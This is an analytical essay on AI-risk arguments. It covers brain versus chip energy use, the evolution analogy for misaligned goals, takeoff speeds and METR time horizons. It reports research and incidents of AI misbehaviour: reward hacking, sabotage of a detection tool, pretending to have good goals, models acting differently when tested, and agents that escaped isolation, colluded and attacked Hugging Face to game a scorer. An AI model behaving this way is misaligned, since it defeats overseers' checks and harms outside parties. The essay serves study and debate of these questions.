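Present hardware uses far more energy than the Landauer limit. Nvidia rates its B200, a chip that many AI companies installed in 2025, at about 1,000 watts and 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is 4.4 × 10^-13 joules per operation, about 150 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. If one synaptic event is equivalent to one operation, the chip uses 2 to 22 times as much energy per operation as the brain. Cannell estimated a factor of about 30 for 2021 chips.

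Running a network the size of a brain takes more energy than this comparison suggests, because a chip keeps the strengths of the connections in separate memory and has to fetch them at every step. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that fetching a brain's worth of connections takes 3,000 joules per step, or 300 kilowatts at a hundred steps a second. A synapse stores its strength where it is used, so the brain sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, and these are about 10,000 times fewer than the connvection strengths. Engineers can reduce the energy needed per copy by running many copies of the network together, since one fetch then serves them all. Cannell estimated that a thousand copies on a thousand chips would need about 1 kilowatt each, a hundred times his figure of 10 watts for a brain.

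The gap narrows if we count the energy used to supply a brain. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* noted that the brains of all Americans together use 6.6 gigawatts, while the system that feeds those people uses about 500 gigawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per person, not counting the sunlight on the crops.

Existing models already do some tasks on little energy. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines but not training. A brain running on 20 watts uses that much in 43 seconds, and most people would need longer than that to write a page in reply. The comparison is biased in the machine's favor, since the median prompt is probably easy and a model that works on a problem for hours uses far more. Even so, the brain's power use is a fair guide to the energy needed for a short written answer,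 though a very poor one to the energy needed to run a brain-sized network on today's chips.

The brain shows that 20 watts can be enough for human thought. A machine might need less, but the first one to match a person at every kind of mental task may well use thousands of times more.

### More power than a body can supply

The brain evolved under constraints on its energy use that do not apply to a data centre. Cannell thought heat was an important constraint, but another commenter on the same post calculated that blood flowing through the brain could carry away about 160 watts while warming by only 3 degrees. If that is right, food and skull size probably limited our ancestors' brains more than cooling did.

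Efficiency depends on what one measures. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared birds with aeroplanes. Birds travel a long way on each calorie, but passengers who want to cross the Atlantic in a few hours care about speed, and jet fuel is cheap enough to make an inefficient aeroplane worth flying. Cannell estimated that electricity for one of his brain-sized agents would cost about $2,000 a year, far less than the wages of the people it might replace.

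His critics therefore asked why a builder couldn't make a brain the size of a factory. Cannell agreed that energy would not stop anyone from building the first human-level AI, and said that one gigawatt, the output of a typical large power station, could eventually run 100 million minds at 10 watts each. In 2023 he thought chip makers could not supply a data centre of that power, but by September 2026 the largest AI data centre had nearly reached one gigawatt.

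A machine can also think faster if it uses more power. Cannell himself calculates that hardware as efficient as the brain would use 10 kilowatts to think a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to think a million times faster, the speed-up that Yudkowsky had imagined. A gigawatt would run a hundred minds at the higher speed. A mind that fast would become hotter than the surface of the sun if it were packed into the volume of a skull, so its builder would have to spread it out, and signals would take longer to cross it.

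Cannell still expected energy to limit a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person. He supposed that overpowering humanity would take the equivalent of 10 billion brains, each needing 10 kilowatts on current chips, for a total of 100 terawatts. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* he puts the world's production at under 5 terawatts, which is about right for electricity alone but several times too low for all energy. Either way, 100 terawatts is out of reach. One of his critics thought that 10 million brains, a thousand times fewer, would probably be enough, because people coordinate so badly that humanity uses little of its combined intelligence. Neither number of brains is derived from physics. Ten million brains would take 100 gigawatts on the same chips, or 100 megawatts on hardware as efficient as a brain.

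## Whether AI systems will pursue the goals they are trained on

Yudkowsky objected when others reasoned from brains to machines, but one of his best-known arguments about AI also starts from biology. Natural selection shaped humans for reproduction alone, and humans ended up wanting many other things. Developers who train an AI towards a goal may therefore get a system that pursues something else. Yudkowsky has made this comparison since 2007, and he and Soares gave it a chapter in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The Standard Analogy*, an invented dialogue, a pessimist promises empirical evidence about AI and then brings up human evolution. This disappoints the optimist, who had hoped for research on how training algorithms behave and has been hearing this analogy to an unrelated field for fifteen years.

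### The argument from natural selection

The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection had a single criterion, *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on through its own offspring and those of its relatives.
2. Humans do not pursue this. They enjoy sex and use condoms, and they love ice cream, which no early human ever ate.
3. In early human conditions, wanting sex and sweet food led to surviving children. Selection acted only on the result, so it could not tell a creature that wanted these things from one that wanted descendants. When conditions changed, the two came apart.
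4. Training an AI is similar in this respect. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page in the book's online supplement, describes both processes as optimisers that blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behaviour.
5. An AI that behaves well in training may therefore want something that merely coincided with good behaviour there. It may pursue that other thing once it becomes more capable or its situation changes.

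Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

The chapter disputes a common intuition, described in AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, that developers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with friendly AIs. Today's chatbots mostly do respond in a friendly way, but the book's supplement argues that a model can imitate friendliness without being friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

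### Genes and weights

In *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, argued against the fourth step based on what each process adjusts.

*Gradient descent*, the usual training algorithm, works on the network itself. For each weight, another name for a parameter, it calculates how the error on the current examples would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

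new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

It does this for billions of weights at once and repeats the process many thousands of times.

Natural selection changes genes slowly. If half of a population carries a variant that gives its carriers 1% more offspring, the variant's share rises by only about a quarter of a percentage point in a generation. The genes build a brain that does its own learning, but Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* also distinguishes selection, which tunes the brain's architecture, starting connections and learning rule, from gradient descent, which is a learning rule.

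Pope therefore compares the genome to the code that developers write to set up training, and the connections in a person's brain to the network's weights. On this view, a person who grows up in a city today has a brain trained in that environment, not one trained in the Stone Age and then moved to the city. Comparing people today with their Stone Age ancestors would then be like comparing two AI models trained on different data, which we would expect to behave differently.

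Pope explains people's desire for ice cream the same way. Selection favoured ancestors who ate sugar and fat, so humans inherited brain circuits that produce a reward when they taste either one. Eating ice cream activates these circuits, which leads people to seek more of it. He concludes that developers should simply avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He adds that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them want it, while a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people value.

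Steven Byrnes, the physicist who criticised Cannell's account of wires, had already drawn this parallel in *Against Evolution as an Analogy for How Humans Will Create AGI* (2021), where he compared the genome with code and a lifetime of learning with training.

Pope and Byrnes seem right about the mechanism, but Pope's remedy is harder than it sounds. He concedes that developers often use reward functions learned by a network, without knowing exactly what those functions reward. Developers who cannot tell which actions they are rewarding cannot reliably stop rewarding the bad ones. They also keep training new models in new environments. When a new model encounters a source of reward that nobody planned for, its situation matches Pope's own description of the ice cream case, so the example is still relevant even though his correction changes what it teaches.

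### Rival comparison cases

If a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to an AI system's training, it should be a better comparison than evolution. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* says that both start from partly random networks, change them by local updates, combine prediction with reward, and use a lot of language. The commenter thinks this comparison leads to a different conclusion than the comparison with evolution does, and that experiments on real language models are better than either.

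The lifetime comparison is more encouraging, since most people who grow up among others come to care about some of them. But adults don't want everything their reward circuits respond to. Many people refuse heroin because they know how strongly it would act on those circuits. So the goals a person learns differ from the reward that shaped them, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

Byrnes remains pessimistic. Children are born with social drives, but he argued in 2025 that nobody had yet designed a reward function that would make an AI care about people in a similar way. People who accept the same comparison can therefore still disagree about the outcome.

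*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a third case. Training a model for a particular task resembles breeding more than it resembles natural selection, because somebody chooses the trait. Paul Christiano made a related argument in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He imagined a programme that bred people for friendliness, run carefully by the smartest of the friendly ones, and thought it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities. His conclusion depends on how well the breeders can tell real friendliness from a good imitation, and proponents of the evolution argument think they can't.

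Others dispute that evolution failed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by the number of copies of genes, which is what natural selection favors, and by that measure the rise of human intelligence was an enormous gain. There are now more than eight billion people, and many of them want children. However, women in more than half of the world's countries now have too few children to replace the population. Evolution looks like a success when judged by the number of gene copies, but a failure when judged by what people want.

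Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thinks people usually choose between such cases to suit a conclusion. Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that is charming when small but might tear your face off as an adult. In 2024 Barnett asked why she had not picked a golden retriever, and suspected that the dog would have undermined her thesis. He made the same complaint about people who pick evolution over lifetime learning. He thinks an analogy supports an estimate only as part of a reference class, which must include all the relevant cases, even the pleasant ones. He would prefer that people argue from detailed models of AI.

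Some of his readers answered that the chimpanzee only has to show that appearances can deceive, and that a single case is enough for that. This is also the best defence of the evolution argument. It refutes anyone who claims that a process must produce the goal it selects for. But it says very little about how often the process fails. Suppose a forecaster starts with no opinion and treats human evolution as one trial that went wrong. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a few trials, gives the chance that the next trial goes wrong:

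(failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2) = (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2) = 2/3

Even an estimate of two in three assumes that training is a trial of the same kind. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident than that, so their confidence must have another basis.

We can now show that an AI system can learn a goal other than the intended one without relying on the analogy with evolution. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which had earned the same reward as collecting the coin throughout training.

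The third step also works on its own as an argument from first principles. Many different goals produce the same behaviour in training, so training based only on behaviour cannot pick out the intended one. To get a probability from this, we would need to know which of those goals gradient descent tends to find, and nobody has a theory that predicts this for large networks.

### How the three processes differ

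The comparison cases can still guide an estimate if we adjust them for known differences. The last column of this table shows whether each difference should raise or lower the chance that an AI ends up with goals its developers did not intend.

| Variable | Natural selection | Learning in one human life | Gradient descent | Adjustment for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | genes, which then build a learning brain | connections in the brain | weights of the network | lower than evolution suggests |
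| Who sets the criterion | nobody | genes, parents and other people | developers, who can inspect the result and start again | lower than evolution suggests |
| Accuracy of the criterion | exact, since reproduction is the target | rough | rough, since tests and graders contain errors | higher than evolution suggests |
| Understanding of the target | none in early humans | partial | often good, including how graders work | could go either way |
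| Inherited social drives | – | strong | none, apart from what the data supply | higher than a human life suggests |
| Learning material | survival and reproduction | experience and language | mostly human writing, then scored tasks | lower than evolution suggests |
| Learning after the main training | each generation starts again | continues for life | weights usually stay fixed during use | could go either way |

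Critics of the evolution argument rarely mention that AI training uses a less accurate criterion than natural selection did, which makes the problem worse for AI. Natural selection acted on reproductive success itself and still produced creatures with other goals. Developers want good work but reward whatever passes their tests, so an AI could pursue its training criterion perfectly and still not do what they want.

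An AI system that understands what its developers want can aim for it, but it can also work out what a grader will accept and aim for that instead. Fixed weights prevent a system from coming to value a new reward while people are using it, but they also prevent it from retaining a correction after the conversation or task ends.

Yudkowsky has suggested that natural selection and gradient descent also differ in how much information they can store. The weights of GPT-3 take up about 350 billion bytes at the usual precision, more than 450 times as much as the human genome. He thinks the genome's small size pushed natural selection towards simpler solutions, so gradient descent should produce something weirder. Pope replies that gradient descent already strongly favours simple solutions, and he sees no particular reason to expect a stronger preference from either process. Until someone measures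 how strongly each process favours simplicity, this difference should not change the estimate much.

### Training a model and testing it

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models on narrow tasks and then measured how they behave outside those tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some recommended that AIs enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and neither did a copy trained on secure code.

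Before publishing, the team showed a list of possible results to AI safety researchers, who rated the actual results as highly surprising. The result fits the evolution argument's general warning that training can instil more than its designers intended, but the argument gave no reason to expect this particular effect.

In a more revealing control, the users in the training data asked for insecure code because they needed it for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same code, but it gave almost no hostile answers to the open questions. Human learning is similar in this respect, since an apprentice who picks locks for a locksmith does not come to think of himself as a burglar. Natural selection has nothing comparable, because a gene spreads or dies out regardless of why its owner acted.

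*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, examined the internal activity of such models. It found a pattern, associated with morally dubious characters in the training text, that grew stronger after the bad training. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. The narrow training had apparently made the models act like a kind of character they had already learned from human writing.

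The insecure code was an artificial case, since no developer would choose such data. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) came closer to commercial practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing the job, for example by making a test program exit early so that it reports success. The team, based mainly at Anthropic, gave a model documents describing such tricks. They then rewarded it for passing programming tests that they knew it could cheat on, taken from Anthropic's own training.

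The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time its behaviour worsened on tests unrelated to the reward. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to have good ones.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made the model behave well in chats but left much of its misconduct in longer tasks. This result supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who had argued that training on behaviour determines the behaviour that developers look at and leaves the rest uncertain.

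None of these arguments fully explains another result of the experiment. The researchers told the model in a short instruction during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases and received the same rewards, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. Pope's principle that a rewarded learner will do similar things in future does not explain this drop unless we know what the model treats as similar. The evolution argument doesn't explain it either. The lifetime comparison does better, since people who bluff at poker do not usually become liars at home, but nobody used it to predict the size of the effect.

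Developers have also tried to train misconduct away. OpenAI and Apollo Research taught models written principles against deception and had them reason about these before acting. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that covert actions, such as lying or secretly underperforming, fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model in 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. Pope would predict this, because the models had a concept of the target and the developers trained on it directly. But the models often noticed that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert actions, so the true improvement is probably smaller than thirtyfold.

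These experiments also bear on how strange an AI's unintended goals will be. In 2023 Yudkowsky made what he called a very unreliable guess that a model trained to predict humans might come to like tiny human-like things that are easier to predict. None of the experiments found anything like this. The models cheated, lied and fantasised about power, all of which are common in human writing. Pope had argued that the data shape an AI's mind more than the details of the learning process do, and that AIs trained on human text would resemble people more than Yudkowsky expected. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes seriously the worry that AIs will have many inhuman drives mixed together, but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

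*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the book's case as a whole is unfalsifiable. The criticism applies at least to this use of evolution. The argument predicts unintended goals without saying which ones, so almost any misconduct fits it, and its supporters can attribute good conduct to imitation. That suspicion has some basis, since models have been found to behave better when they notice they are being tested. But because the argument fits both good and bad conduct, neither is strong evidence for it.

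### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that act on a computer by themselves, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the flag, as proof. This was impossible in an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

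The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about it.

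Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model judged that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

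An agent that learned from reward would behave like this if its training had often rewarded it for passing by cheating. The evolution argument also fits. In training, doing the task would usually have satisfied the scorer too, but when the task was impossible, the agent could satisfy the scorer only by cheating. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, suggests a simpler explanation, that an agent trying very hard to complete its task will find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator, whatever its other goals are.

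None of these accounts predicted how the agents treated each other. Some ruined their own chances so that the others could learn how the system worked. One agreed to end its run early with a very large budget left, after reasoning that its own prospects were probably near zero. Another planned an experiment on the scorer but dropped it just before submitting because the risk to its own result was too great. A pure desire for a high score explains the agent that dropped its experiment better than the one that ended its run early. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents, which may explain much of their helpfulness.

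The incident also tests Pope's 2023 claim that optimising a network for an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. The agents' preoccupation with the scorer is some evidence against this claim. However, their instructions told them to obtain the flag and warned that other methods would fail, so the prompt may have supplied part of the goal. Many agents identified the attack as outside their task. One noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and decided to continue.

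The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks it would help to remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. If agents trained without the tasks that rewarded cheating no longer looked for the scorer, that would support Pope's account. If they still looked for it, the cause would have to be the instructions, the rest of the training or a goal that nobody had knowingly rewarded.

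## How suddenly abilities will grow: the rise of humans and the trend lines

The harm an unintended goal can do depends partly on how quickly the AI becomes more capable. If abilities grow over several years, developers can find a bad goal in a weak system and try to correct it before they build a strong one, but they may not have time to do this if abilities grow within weeks. Some forecasters estimate the speed from the rise of humans, whose ancestors lived much like other apes for millions of years before their descendants built farms and cities across the planet. Others extrapolate from AI's progress over the last few years.

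### From apes to humans

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's but has the same kinds of cells. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated what follows from this. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of their effect on the world. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he inferred that a small change to an ape's brain had produced a very wide range of abilities at once. Early humans needed to chip flint axes and outwit each other, and much the same brain could later design a nuclear power station. If such a change exists, AI developers could stumble on it too.

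Christiano had answered this argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on technology or on knowledge from earlier generations, so there was little natural selection for skill at using either. An easy improvement may have been available for a long time before selection began to favour it. Developers always want more useful systems, so Christiano expected them to find such improvements early and in small steps.

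Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in a conversation with Yudkowsky from the same series. He had found the comparison with humans fairly compelling until he looked into the details. He concluded that part of the human gain came from a sharp cultural shift, as people began to build on what others had learned, and that AI training would include no such shift. Yudkowsky answered that AIs would have other advantages that humans lacked. For example, the owner of an AI could plausibly just run more of it, whereas nobody can join ten brains into a larger one.

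Ngo replied that it was still difficult to make a trained network use more computation while it ran. Yudkowsky expected researchers to invent designs without this limit, and he was right. Since late 2024, developers have sold models that work through a problem at length before answering, which improves their answers. Progress on long tasks has been faster since then, but the new method has not produced anything close to the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

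Ngo had examined Christiano's reply in more detail in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He cited research on how accurately animals copy skills from each other. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the average number of attempts up to the first failure is:

1 ÷ (1 − p)

At 90% accuracy, there is on average one error every 10 attempts, at 95% one every 20, and at 99% one every 100. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore have made culture suddenly worthwhile. If AI abilities depend on each other in a similar way, they could also jump, even if developers had been trying to make AI useful all along.

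Christiano's reply holds only if a simple change would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and if developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Ngo put the chances of these at 50% and 30%, which gives a 15% chance of both if they are independent, though he stressed that his numbers were rough. He doubted that developers would pursue every such change because researchers had dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. A neglected idea may also have a larger effect if someone discovers it late, when far more computing power is available.

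But Ngo also had a good reason to expect smoother progress in AI. People can supply whatever abilities an AI lacks, so a system with gaps is still useful. Early humans had no other species to do this for them. Ngo thought humans would have developed more gradually if they could have learned culture from another species.

The rise of humans is also a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests looking at other pairs of species that live side by side. Chimpanzees are cleverer than the leopards they share forests with, but this has not given them anything like the control over leopards that humans have over both species.

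Even if we accept the comparison, it is hard to turn into a length of time, because the answer depends almost entirely on the starting point we choose. Yudkowsky noted that humans took about 10,000 years, a very short time for evolution, to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI. He guessed that the same step would take an AI a month, or possibly an hour. He showed no calculation, but we can try one. Ten thousand years is about 1/600 of the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and 1/600 of the 70 years of AI research is six weeks. If we start instead from the first nervous systems, some 500 million years ago, the same calculation gives 12 hours.

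### Smooth inputs and sudden outputs

Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling within some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, because he thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep weaker systems from changing the economy much. Years of growth figures might therefore not have shown which of them was right.

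They disagreed more usefully about self-improvement. Christiano argued that people would build an AI that was mediocre at improving itself before they built one that was great at it. Yudkowsky agreed but thought the mediocre one might come only days earlier. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction grows if each neutron produces more than one other on average, so a small, smooth increase in that average can turn a dying reaction into an explosive one. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons, an average of 0.999 leaves only about 45 after 10,000 generations, while an average of 1.001 leaves about 22 billion.

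Christiano modeled research progress as the sum of what people and AI contribute. Suppose people contribute one unit of progress a year and AI's contribution doubles annually. Four years before AI matches people, it adds 6% to the pace they set alone. In the following years it adds 12%, 25%, 50% and then 100%. In this model, research never jumps from a human pace to an enormously faster one, because AI is only about as fast as people when it overtakes them. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. He also doubted that anyone could graph real progress in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his related point that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know what to measure, even if it didn't look gradual at the time.

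The additive model is more informative than the reactor analogy, since it predicts several years of visible speed-up. But it assumes that AI's contribution grows steadily, which Yudkowsky denied. Christiano expected that AI would at some point double the pace of the whole field, and he would have been wrong if it never did. He expected the pace to double again after perhaps six months, then again after three.

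In a follow-up discussion by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rohin Shah and Rob Bensinger debated which reference class to use for AI. Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, supposed that one past technology in twenty had made a sudden large impact. He would then start from a 5% chance for AI, and he saw no feature of AI that called for a large adjustment. Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought this was like standing in a bookshop and worrying that it might not sell books because most shops don't. He based his own estimate on humans, the one known case of general intelligence. They disagreed mainly about whether general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks do, as a nuclear bomb differs from a conventional one. Shah saw no reason to think so, and the lack of any large change in method since then supports his view.

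### A gold medal in mathematics

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding an event to which they gave clearly different odds. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best school students attempt six problems. Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at any contest from 2022 to 2025, and less than a 4% chance that one would be able to solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI being able to win gold above 16%.

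In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei also said the company had not used a narrow method built for the task. Google DeepMind reported a gold-level result a few days later. Both models solved five problems and missed the sixth, which was the hardest by the rule Christiano had set. Yudkowsky was therefore closer on the gold medal, but Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem were justified.

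The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour him by 16 to 8, which raises the chance that he is the better guide from 50% to 67%. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, giving him a 52% chance of being the better guide. One commenter thought a factor of two was far too large, because neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%.

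But he also warned that the result would be weak evidence about how well extending trends works, because hardly anyone had invested in proving theorems by machine and there was almost no trend to extend. His view had always allowed for sudden progress in neglected fields. A surprise in a field that many companies had been working on for years would have been stronger evidence against his view.

Ngo's analogy between mathematics and Go held up fairly well. In 2021 he guessed that AI could do mathematics "shallowly", as it did Go, by practised pattern recognition without deep thought. He expected this to need new techniques, and it did. Yudkowsky also suspected that mathematics was shallower than science, but pointed out that AI had mastered Go and not mathematics. The medals show that AI can solve competition problems, but they don't show how shallow its solutions were.

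### Fitting a time horizon

For a trend that many companies have worked on, forecasters most often use the time horizons published by METR. The organisation first has skilled people do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

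Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half. The exponent b shows how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. These values imply a b of about 0.6, so the model should complete roughly a third of the tasks that take a person 40 hours.

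The choice of success rate affects how fast progress looks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months before Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of 5.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 66 minutes. Over those two months, the leading 50% horizon doubled, while the leading 80% horizon rose by 6%.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded time horizons that allow a simple test of the trend. GPT-4 managed tasks of 4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 managed 3 hours in August 2025. That is a 45-fold increase, or 5.5 doublings, in 29 months, so the horizon doubled every 5.3 months. Extending this trend by six months predicts 6.6 hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was nearly twice as long, but its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so we can't tell whether progress had sped up or the old trend had continued.

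The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks long enough for the best models to fail. With the exponent above, a model that completes 56% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 12 hours, and one that completes 66% has a horizon of 24 hours. If METR had ten such tasks, one extra success would double the result. METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore calls values above 16 hours unreliable with the present tasks, and it puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours.

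Harder tasks would help, but they are slow to make, and length is not the only difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators handled the runs. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports the same ceiling effect on a separate measure, which covers tasks that a model does without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, so the fitted curve described its results less well.

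### Three doubling times

The doubling time also depends on which years go into the fit. It was about 207 days over 2019 to 2025, but for models released since 2024 it was 89 days in METR's January 2026 table. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were about four months. The next table extends each rate from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, counting a month's work as 167 hours and a year's as 2,000.

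| Doubling time | Horizon in February 2027 | Reaches a month's work | Reaches a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 41 hours | April 2028 | April 2030 |
| 122 days (four months) | 95 hours | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 89 days | 206 hours | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The starting point matters about as much as the rate. Going from 5 to 66 hours takes 3.7 doublings, or 15 months at the middle rate.

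The choice of tasks also changes the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports results from a larger set of tasks, on which METR测 some of the same models again. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

A longer window averages out such accidents but includes years when developers worked differently. The shorter window covers the models that reason at length, so it is the better guide if that method caused the speed-up. But it rests on few models, so a couple of errors can shift the estimate a lot. The four-month figure is a sensible middle choice, as long as developers keep making progress the way they do now.

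### When AI does the research

Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that a trend may fail once machines take over the work behind it, and AI companies now use their own models to develop the next ones. For some time the effect on the pace of progress was hard to see. Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration, and in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

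METR then published a much larger investigation on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to late October, interviewed employees, and saw data on training and on unreleased models. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate from Anthropic's own index of benchmarks was 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one.

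If METR is right, extending Anthropic's trend line from October 2025 would have predicted only half of the progress that followed. The trend broke mainly for the reason Yudkowsky gave, but the first effect was to double progress over a year, with people still in charge. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it does little of the research on its own. This resembles Christiano's additive model much more than Yudkowsky's reactor analogy.

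There are several reasons for caution. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Employees also guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence.

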